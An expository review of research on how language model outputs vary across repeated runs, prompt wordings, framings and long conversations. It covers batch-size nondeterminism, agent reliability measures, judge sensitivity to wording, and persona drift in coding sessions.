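To test this account, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This split produced only two branches, so most of the 80 versions must come from later near-ties.

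The company then rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers so that each adds them in the same order at any batch size. One of them is attention, the step in which a model draws on earlier tokens. If a text has 1,000 earlier tokens, ordinary software might divide them into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, and divide them differently when the server is under a different load. The new version always uses parts of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in the last part. With these changes, all 1,000 completions were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A smaller model took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short replies, compared with 26 seconds on the standard software.

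Other developers soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving open models. Over 50 trials, one test produced 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, while every test produced only one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34%, which LMSYS compares with the 62% implied by the earlier figures, although the two groups timed different workloads. The mode also works at higher temperatures, because the random draw depends only on the input and a user-supplied seed.

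At release, the mode worked only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) names two further methods, LLM-42 and CoRun, but argues that a controlled business process can use a non-deterministic model as long as the model's variation does not reach the process's authoritative records.

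The Feynman experiment shows that batch effects can explain all the variation on one server. Variation in commercial services may have other causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the GPUs also affect responses. The effect was especially strong in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can change the chain of reasoning and sometimes the answer.

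Results from researchers' own machines are mixed. Atil and colleagues got fully repeatable output from Llama 3 8B on local GPUs with no speed optimisations. Nicholson processed one request at a time on a local GPU, with fixed seeds, and still got two or three different texts per prompt from Llama, which batch size can't explain. Nicholson did not trace the cause, but one possibility is prefix caching, in which the server reuses its work on an earlier prompt with the same opening and may then group the additions differently.

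### When the answer changes too

This variation can change the substance of a reply, more often on some tasks than on others. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, collected 3.4 million outputs from three OpenAI models on finance and accounting tasks. They ran each task 50 times at a temperature of zero, with a new seed each time. When GPT-4o-mini classified sentences from annual reports by whether they were about the future, all 50 runs gave the same answer for 96% of the sentences. When it sorted sentences from the US central bank's policy statements into five grades, from favouring low interest rates to favouring high ones, all 50 runs gave the same grade for only 56%.

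When GPT-4o repeatedly forecast company earnings from the same prompt, its forecasts nearly always matched on whether earnings would rise or fall, but it gave the same figure every time in only 29% of cases. Its figures differed by an average of 2% between runs, compared with 10% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo. An investor who only wants the direction could rely on one run, but someone using the figure in a valuation might want several.

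Wang and Wang also conclude that the models are more consistent than human experts. On financial news sentences whose tone only 50 to 75% of the experts agreed on, repeated runs of the same model agreed 97 to 98% of the time. But this compares one model with itself and several people with one another. It would be fairer to ask the same expert twice, or to ask several models once each.

In *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave three language models 518 exam questions and 90 real cases of rare disease to diagnose. They ran each model 100 times on every case with each of five prompts, at a temperature of 0.5, which produced 912,000 diagnoses. For four of the five prompts, ChatGPT-4's repeatability did not differ significantly between the exam cases it diagnosed correctly and those it got wrong. If that is right, a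 doctor can't use a model's consistency as a sign that its diagnosis is correct.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the number of runs suggests. The labels for correct and incorrect diagnoses came from an earlier study's outputs, not from the 100 new runs. One of the two repeatability scores is an average embedding similarity, rescaled so that even two texts with unrelated vectors (a cosine of zero) score 0.5. The other is based on how uncertain the model is about each next token:

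internal repeatability = 1 − (average entropy of the next token / log₂ k)

where k is the number of candidate tokens, here 30. This formula never compares one run with another. A model that was equally unsure in every run would get a low score even if its probabilities were exactly the same each time.

Creative tasks leave the most room for variation. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and drew 100 replies for each pair of model and prompt, at the providers' default settings. They then divided the variance in the scores according to its source:

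score = overall mean + model + prompt + interaction of model and prompt + run

Differences between repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variance in the originality of ideas and 34% of the variance in the number of ideas per reply. The 34% is a large share given how much the models differed from one another. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 14 ideas per reply, and one version of Qwen 3 averaged 48. The figures cover only one object, so they may not apply to other creative work. An earlier study, *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), also found substantial variation within models across two creativity tests.

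Newer models still give varying answers to a repeated prompt. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) had several models extract the main themes from the same customer comments up to ten times per question. It measured "theme churn", which is higher when more themes in one run have no match in another. Churn was 0.62 for Claude Fable 5, 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For Fable, it rose from 0.55 with 100 comments to 0.73 with 5,000. The paper also presents a system called TGA that scored zero, so its authors had some incentive to choose a demanding measure. Even so, a company using such a list to plan its products might get different priorities from a second run.

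Average scores can hide these changes. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided twice which of 1,131 research papers a literature review should keep. It kept 493 the first time and 509 the second, but it made different decisions about 94 papers. Of the 316 papers that belonged in the review, the two runs found 261 and 262, with only 247 in common. Keeping every paper that either run selected would have raised the total to 276.

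On some tests the overall score barely changes between runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini on project management questions had a standard deviation of at most 0.6 points between runs. The standard deviation was larger on the 60 hardware-design tasks in *GateTruth* (2026), at 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If those estimates are right, a gap of up to 6 points between single runs of the two models could easily be due to chance. Each estimate is based on only three runs, but two more runs of all three models in the test cost just $5.63.

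The usual remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Wang and Wang tested this on central-bank sentences where GPT-4o-mini's runs disagreed. The most common label accounted for 82% of answers from single runs, and 91% when each answer was the majority of a few runs. Most of the gain came from the first three to five runs.

With two options, voting improves accuracy only if each run is more often right than wrong. The majority of five runs is right 68% of the time if each run has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance. Wang and Wang saw both patterns on news sentences whose tone the models labelled inconsistently. Voting raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy score (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) from 0.75 to 0.84 and lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from 0.29 to below 0.23. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) took the majority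 of ten runs when models assessed scientific papers, and accuracy improved in only 14 of 64 configurations.

### Repeated runs of agents

An agent makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what it sees next. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of agents that look for security flaws, gives an upper limit on how often two runs can match. If no single decision has more than a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, two runs of L decisions take the same path with a probability of at most

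κ^L

With κ at 0.99, this limit is 37% for 100 decisions and 5% for 300. It applies only to the path, since two runs can take different paths and both succeed. In a similar calculation for results, Atil and colleagues estimate that a dialogue system that depends on four classifiers, each 95% stable, would work as intended 81% of the time. This assumes that the failures are independent and that no later step corrects them.

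For someone who relies on an agent every day, the average success rate can mislead. Suppose an agent succeeds at task i with probability p_i, and there are T tasks. Then

average success = (1/T) Σ_i p_i

success on all k attempts = (1/T) Σ_i p_i^k

success on at least one of k attempts = (1/T) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^k]

Two agents can both average 80% but differ in how consistently they succeed at each task. If one has an 80% chance of success on every task, it will succeed in all five of five attempts on about 33% of tasks. That figure is 80% for an agent that always succeeds at four fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest. Users can learn which tasks to give the second agent, but not the first. Retrying helps more with the first, since at least one of five attempts will almost certainly work.

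Raising an observed success rate to the power k gives a biased estimate of the quantity in the second formula. If an agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs, this method puts the chance of three successes in a row at 0.8³, or about 51%. The unbiased estimate is 40%, because only four of the ten ways to choose three of those five runs contain no failure.

The same measures apply to models that give a single answer. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave current models 25 solvable engineering problems three times each. GPT-6 Astra solved all of them every time. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs. Its average success rate was therefore between 75% and 85%, but it solved only 64% of the problems every time.

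An agent's average score can stay the same between runs while its results on individual tasks change. In *ComponentBench* (2026), GPT-5 mini operated websites from screenshots and passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two runs. Yet 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between the runs, about 24 from pass to fail and about 24 from fail to pass.

*WatchPoint* (2026) tested whether feedback from a simulated user helps coding agents. The simulated user intervenes only after a first attempt fails, so comparing first attempts with and without it provided an incidental null test. First attempts should have gone equally well in both conditions, but 11.5% of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail, even at a temperature of zero. The success rate fell from 25% to zero for one software project and rose from zero to 25% for another. Without the null test, readers might have attributed these changes to the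 simulated user.

Agents that analyse data can also reach different conclusions from the same numbers. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents decided whether a dataset contained evidence that investment returns are predictable. With Opus, Sol and Terra, three runs on the same data all agreed in 70 to 85% of cases. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, all three agreed on 45% of the datasets with no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

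Failed runs complicate such comparisons. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) repeated a multi-step data analysis ten times per configuration and found that even a temperature of zero did not guarantee the same results. In one setting, GPT-5-mini produced a regression in only 33 of 40 attempts. A chart of the completed regressions omits the seven failures and so understates how much the runs varied.

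Users who can't lower the temperature can often choose how long a model reasons. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) found that more reasoning reduced the differences between programs that Claude wrote from identical instructions. The study was observational and compared groups of only six or seven runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Agentic Security* focuses more on the software around the model, and recommends using fixed rules where they suffice, limiting the number of turns, and checking the format of every intermediate output.

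### Repeats on different days

Repeats collected in one afternoon can't show drift over time, but spreading them over weeks may mix drift with random variation between runs. Wang and Wang collected theirs over 50 days, from late December 2024 to mid-February 2025. If OpenAI changed the service during that period, the inconsistency they report includes the effect of the change. Comparing the 1,225 pairs formed by their 50 runs could test for this. If the service changed, runs from the same week should agree more often than runs from different months.

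The model's input may differ even when a user repeats the same prompt, because the hidden system prompt can contain the date. *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this date can alter a model's output, and that repeated runs gave identical results with the date fixed. A user who asks the same question before and after midnight may therefore mistake the effect of the date for randomness or an update.

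Since exact repetition is often impossible, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes a looser standard. Researchers should report the exact model version, the settings and the date of access, and run each task several times. A later attempt counts as a replication if its results fall within a margin set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. This standard allows for noise, but it would also miss any change in the service that keeps results within the margin.

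This difficulty arose in the engineering study with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 in the first round of tests, but lost that advantage in a second round begun about a day later with the same prompts, software and model identifier. Its score dropped by more than the spread of its three earlier runs, while the scores of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 hardly changed. The researchers could not tell whether the service had changed or whether three runs had understated its normal variation. Even if nothing changes and no scores tie, a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. After 39 runs, the chance that the next one falls outside the earlier range is 5%.

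## Experiments that change the wording of the prompt

Researchers measure wording sensitivity by altering a prompt's phrasing, the order or labels of its options, or the text that surrounds the question.

### Early format tests and the argument over scoring

In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting of test questions, such as spacing and punctuation, moved accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points on some benchmarks (cited in Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, *JudgeSense*, 2026). Labelling the answer options with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

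*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Many tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and count the most likely letter as its choice, without having it write an answer. If the model was about to write "The correct option is B", all four letters have low probabilities at that point, and their order may mean little. Other tests search the reply for a fixed pattern and may reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. With either method, a new prompt format can change the score even when the model would give a user the same answer.

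Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt templates. They scored the answers by each benchmark's usual rules, where it had them, and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compare each reply with the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under the usual rules ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the AI judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with so small a deviation over 12 templates. A range of 1.7 points would fit. On a mathematics benchmark whose scoring rules recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little under either method, as expected if rigid scoring rules cause much of the variation elsewhere.

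As with repeated runs, a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions. For the other 27%, at least one wording turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Some of these changes may be run-to-run variation, which persists at a temperature of zero. Rigid scoring probably explains the largest swings in average accuracy, but these changes are common enough that we can't assume it also explains why one user's answer changes.

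### When the judge is sensitive to wording

Using an AI judge to remove scoring errors makes the judge's own sensitivity important. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items, with two instructions for each item. One pair asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw each item twice with each wording, which allowed the researchers to calculate

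effect of rewording = agreement between wordings − agreement between repeats

If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of repeats and 90% of rewordings, the effect is −7 percentage points.

This subtraction misleads when a judge is very noisy. If a judge's repeats agree only 60% of the time on a two-way choice, agreement cannot fall much further when the prompt is reworded, so rewording will seem almost harmless. The researchers therefore do not interpret any result where repeat agreement is below 90%. When they ran a judge inside an agent's software instead of calling it directly, the estimated effect of wording shrank, but only because the judge's repeats had become much less consistent.

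Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect passed the researchers' threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest, about three times the next largest, when judge models rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The evidence is weaker than 25 judges might suggest, because models from one company may share habits. When the researchers grouped the judges by company, two of the paper's four claims no longer held.

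Hua's judge had the easier task of comparing a reply with a known answer. Verdicts may be less stable when a judge must assess quality without one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges chose the better of two responses to each question 20 times under each of two equivalent prompts. The majority verdict changed between prompts on 2 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 3 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. With so few questions, the true rate for GPT-4o-mini could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

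Negating the question is a harder test. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models pairs of questions such as "Is this response toxic?" and "Is this response non-toxic?" A consistent judge must give opposite answers. They used 1,000 examples each for truthfulness, toxicity and grammar, and 300 for whether a reply gave real help towards a prohibited goal. The average share of contradictory pairs ranged from 5.69% for GPT-5-mini to 66.29% for Llama 3.2 1B. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity pairs, compared with 6% for the 7B version.

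The researchers also report that Llama models lean slightly towards agreement, by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, and OpenAI's models slightly towards rejection, by 0.6 to 1.4 points. A model with a small leaning can still be severely inconsistent. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself on two thirds of pairs, but its leaning was only 0.2 points because its surplus "yes" answers offset its surplus "no" answers.

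### Separating a verdict from the words that express it

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether it approves of an action and "no" again when asked whether it opposes that action. The model may favour the word "no", or whichever option comes last in "yes or no", or it may tend to reject any proposition. The two answers alone can't show which of these is happening. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, designed an experiment to separate these possibilities.

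Huang used 20 established moral dilemmas, each a choice between following a rule and causing harm or breaking the rule for a greater benefit. The story stayed fixed while the question and answer format changed. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, for a total of 1,353,104 calls. Every call was a new conversation at temperature 1 with no system prompt, except for a one-line instruction to the two Gemini models. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about veterinary medicine.

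The basic comparison swaps one verb: "Do you APPROVE" becomes "Do you OPPOSE". Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" expresses that choice, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

A model with probabilities of 90% and 90% has a stance of 0.8 and a pull of 0. A model with 70% and 30% has a stance of 0 and a pull of 0.4, so its apparent moral preference depends entirely on the word used to express it.

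This pull still mixes the word with its position. Huang therefore asked every question with both "yes or no" and "no or yes":

pull with "yes or no" = word effect + position effect

pull with "no or yes" = word effect − position effect

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the two pulls were −0.91 and −0.48. Half their sum gives a word effect of −0.70, towards "no", and half their difference gives a position effect of −0.21, towards the option printed last. Both effects are large on a scale from −1 to 1.

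A final step separates a preference for answering yes from the model's stance on the issue. The model answers with a letter, and the prompt sets A to mean yes and B no, or the reverse. Combining the two letter meanings with two verbs ("approve" and "oppose") and two printed orders gives eight forms. Averaging over all eight cancels the effects of stance, letter and position. A model with no preference for answering yes should choose the letter that means yes half the time, because if it agrees that it approves of something, it should deny that it opposes it.

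With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna looked almost unbiased in the yes/no test, where its score of −0.08 was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the letter test, it gave the affirmative verdict about 71% of the time, a score of +0.42, while Sonnet 4.5 scored only +0.04 on the same test. An audit that used only yes/no questions would have ranked Luna among the least biased models and Sonnet 4.5 as the most biased, and would have missed Luna's largest bias.

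Luna's bias depended on how Huang reversed the question. When he rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, the bias score fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and the word effect went from almost zero to −0.29. The scores therefore depend on the particular rewording as well as the model, so they are not fixed traits of the model.

### When wording matters most

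Wording had its largest effect when a model was close to undecided. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's stance as measured by ratings, m is its susceptibility to wording, and s is small for a decisive model and large for a hesitant one. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When θ is 0, the two wordings give probabilities of 73% and 27%. When θ is 0.8, they give 99% and 95%. By this account, wording is more likely to change a model's advice about a borderline job offer than about an obvious scam.

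The same account explains why a small average effect does not prove that a model is robust. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no word effect. Gemini 3 Flash was near a tie on only three, so its small average effect is weak evidence about how it would handle closer dilemmas. Huang also tested the curve by fitting it to Claude Haiku 4.5 and predicting the results for ten new dilemmas. The predicted average word effect was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49, while the values for position were −0.37 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39 between predicted and observed effects.

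More reasoning reduced some of the effects. With a reasoning budget, Sonnet 4.5's yes/no pull shrank from −0.91 to −0.22, and at high effort Luna's preference for affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost eliminated the position effect but left the word effect in place, although Huang collected those answers about two weeks after the ones without reasoning. A model may also not reason even when a reasoning setting is chosen. At low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls.

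### Why repeats do not average out wording

To measure stance without yes/no questions, Huang had each model rate both courses of action using 24 forms of the prompt. The forms varied in their scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), in which end of the scale was good, and in their question (whether an action was acceptable, whether it was right, or whether someone should do it). Huang then separated the variance between forms into the part due to the form itself and the part due to random differences between repeats.

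Variation between repeats of the same wording made up 9.8% of the variance in the median configuration and at most 27.9% in any configuration. Even unlimited repeats of every wording would therefore cut the median variance by only about a tenth, and the typical spread between wordings by about 5%. Averaging over different wordings reduces the spread more, and four wordings would halve it if their effects were independent. Most of the variance came from the choice between "acceptable", "right" and "should" and from the direction of the scale, while the length of the scale contributed only 2 to 3%.

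These shares apply to ratings and may differ for the yes/no forms. They also explain how a user could mistake consistency for a settled opinion, since 40% of the repeated rating questions got exactly the same answer every time at a temperature of 1.

Letting the models state their decisions in free text avoided much of the problem. Two other models, from different families, acted as judges and classified each response. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The median correlation between the results and the ratings was 0.87. These judges may have been steadier than judges asked to rate coherence because they only recorded a decision the model had already stated.

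### Text the user never typed

Text that the user doesn't see can also change a prompt. Huang intercepted the requests sent by command-line clients, which developers use to work with a model from a text terminal, often to write code. In its default configuration, the Claude client surrounded a 1,295-character question with a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering, descriptions of 30 tools and roughly 5,500 characters about the user's environment. OpenAI's Codex client added a 21,335-character prompt, another 6,718-character message and eight tools. Google's Gemini client added a general instruction, 15 tools and information about the session.

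Users could reduce these additions but not remove them. At minimum, the Claude client added a 136-character system message and a reminder of about 370 characters. Codex still sent a short instruction and descriptions of four tools, which took up about 1,072 tokens.

Huang compared answers collected earlier through such clients with answers from direct API calls and found that the difference depended heavily on the model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the share of answers in a readable format differed by 41 percentage points, and the model's yes/no pull changed by 0.23. For GPT-5.5, the share differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and the model's biases hardly changed. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings shifted by an average of 0.34 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite shifted by 0.06.

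The hidden text may not have caused all of these differences, because the two sets of answers came from different dates. Huang could partly separate the effect of the text from the effect of the date for Sonnet 4.6, which had changed between June and August under the same model identifier. Most of the apparent effect of the client on that model was a change over time. A developer who gets different advice from a coding client and a direct API call should therefore compare both on the same day before attributing the difference to the client or an update.

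### The same facts with a different emphasis

*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader kind of rewording. Its benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 two-option decisions drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The model first chooses an option based on a plain description. The researchers then rewrite the description to favour the rejected option, while trying to keep the facts the same.

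The experiment rewords the scenario in three ways. *Value-tinted narration* retells it to stress values that support the option the model rejected. *Temporal slice* describes the rejected option by its immediate consequences and the chosen one by its long-term consequences. *Narrative vividness* makes the rejected option more concrete. For example, "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The table shows how many decisions flipped, with the flip rate for an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

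| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Temporal slice | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Narrative vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Value-tinted narration raised the flip rate 15 to 26 percentage points above the rate for paraphrases, and the temporal framing raised it 7 to 18 points above. Vividness did not raise it. The average flip rate across the three models is 27.6%, though much of this flipping would also occur with paraphrases. The paper's abstract gives the average as 28.6%, which is the figure for Llama alone.

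Every framing pushed against the model's first choice, so the flip rates are closer to what a persuasive user could achieve than to the effect of an accidental change in phrasing. Some rewrites may also have changed the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which no longer calls the ideology harmful, so a careful person might reasonably decide differently. An AI grader gave the rewrites high scores for preserving facts, and its scores broadly matched human ones, but a high score does not settle whether the facts stayed the same in a case like this.

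Hwang, Kim and colleagues propose a remedy, VALIGN, that changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at a given layer. First, a system prompt tells the model to step back from urgency and vividness and rely on its core values. Next, the software adds a direction w, taken from the model's state when asked what values guide its decisions. Finally, it removes the four directions v_i that capture most of the difference between framed and plain descriptions in the temporal and vividness tests:

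h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − Σ_i (h* · v_i) v_i

where h is the original state and α sets the strength of the added direction. VALIGN cut the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so users of a hosted model can't apply it. A model could also lower its flip rate by ignoring details that ought to matter.

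Instructing the models to be objective raised their flip rates to between 51% and 53%. The researchers interpret this as greater sensitivity to framing. But choices made by coin toss would flip half the time, so the instruction may instead have made the models' choices close to random. Repeating the plain descriptions with the same instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

### Proposed causes

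Models' tendencies to favour options in certain positions and to agree have the most direct experimental support. Huang changed the verb, the labels and the order independently, so he could attribute part of the variation to each. His results do not support a universal tendency to say yes. In the yes/no test, Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first. Some of these preferences reversed with other labels.

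Learned associations with particular words are another likely cause. Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with 13 other pairs of labels, including numerals, symbols and words in several languages. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, real yes/no words had a stronger effect than arbitrary labels, by 0.37 on his scale, but the gap disappeared with reasoning. This is direct evidence that the choice of word matters, but testing how the model acquired the association would require training models on different text.

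Hwang, Kim and colleagues also looked for associations with framing inside the models. They used the logit lens, which converts hidden states at successive layers into the words those states make most likely. Temporal framing brought up words such as "immediate" and "instantly", mainly in the later layers. This is only a correlation, but the researchers also tested an intervention. When they ran VALIGN without the step that removes framing-related directions, Llama's flip rate under temporal framing rose from 13.3% to 45.6%, so those directions do affect the decision. Their origin in training is unknown.

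A third explanation is that many prompts don't fully specify the task. For example, a prompt might contain a film review but no instruction to answer "positive" or "negative". *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) tested this by comparing minimal prompts with ones that included instructions. The instructions improved performance and reduced variation, and worked examples removed most of the sensitivity caused by underspecification.

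Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time. Underspecified prompts were twice as likely to perform worse when the model or prompt changed, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Listing every requirement did not reliably help, because requirements can conflict and models struggle to follow many at once. In the moral dilemmas, changing a single verb or label altered the model's apparent decision even though the prompt specified exactly which answers it could give, so an unclear answer format can't explain those changes either.

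## Experiments with long conversations and agent sessions

If a model's advice changes late in a conversation, the cause may be the length of the earlier text, its content, the model's own replies, or run-to-run variation. Researchers separate these causes in two main ways. They give a model the same task both in one message and split across several, or they ask it the same question at different points in a transcript and compare the answers with its answers after meaningless text of the same length.

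### The same task at once or in pieces

For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues took 600 tasks that models usually receive in a single message and divided each into short pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user, played by another language model, first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight. The user then says how many snowballs he makes an hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt, each in a separate message. The model replies to every message.

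Dividing a task also rewords it, so the researchers included a control that puts all the pieces into one message as a list. The 15 models kept 95% of their original performance with the list but lost an average of 39% when the pieces arrived one by one. Rewording therefore explains little of the loss, and so does the number of messages. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task in two was enough to cause the loss, and splitting it into eight did not make reliability much worse.

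The researchers ran every conversation ten times and summarised the scores, from 0 to 100, with two measures:

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports that aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability more than doubled, and interprets this as a loss of reliability much more than of ability. The measures are biased towards that interpretation because four of the six kinds of task are pass-or-fail. On such a task, a model that drops from ten successes in ten runs to five keeps an aptitude of 100, while its unreliability jumps from 0 to 100. The temperature test is better evidence, because a temperature of zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 when the task came all at once but left it at about 30 when the task came in pieces. Small differences between runs have more chances to grow over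 several replies than within one.

Current models show the same loss. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 of these tasks. Average accuracy fell from 91.7% to 55.4% when the task came in pieces. Luna's accuracy fell only from 96% to 93% on programming, but from 94% to 43% on database queries. The database result needs some caution because five of the eight models got either 45 or 46 of the 107 queries right, although they differed widely on other tasks. Something in the dialogues or the scoring may be limiting them all to about the same score.

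The size of the loss also depends on the choice of tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Luna lost 14 points, about half as much as in the other study. Their average includes summaries of long documents, on which models lose little.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when users make a suggestion and then withdraw it. In one example, a user is buying four bags and the correct total is $300. The user suggests two bags instead, then withdraws the suggestion, so the answer is still $300. Withdrawn suggestions lowered accuracy by a further 8 points, and the rejected content appeared in 60% of the new errors. Even two messages of clarification that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4 points. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points when a single message contained both the suggestion and its withdrawal, so the harm does not require a conversation.

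Restating the requirements late in a conversation only partly restores performance. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that repeated all the requirements, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, but it scored 91% when given the same requirements in a fresh conversation. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation probably caused the remaining 14-point gap. A user whose long conversation has gone wrong would do better to start a new one with a single, complete request.

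Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a task given in pieces as they would to the whole task. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

### Coding sessions and the assistant's manner

A conversation can also change how a model presents itself. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 57 long sessions from 29 people who had used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI for their own work. To measure a model partway through a session, the researchers copied the session up to that point, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so that no question could affect the session or a later question. To control for length, they asked the same question after filler text with the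 same number of characters and pattern of turns.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores each answer from 0 to 3 according to how well it keeps to the reserved manner of an assistant. Asked for its favourite programming language after filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 disclaims personal preferences and then compares several languages, which scores 3. Late in a real session it picks Python and argues for it, which scores 0. The measure of drift is

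drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The main comparison covered 23 models from 10 organisations and used 12 points in a single Claude Code session of 9,643 steps. On five questions about coding and the model itself, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single point in the session. The table lists a selection of the other gaps.

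| Model | After filler | After real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
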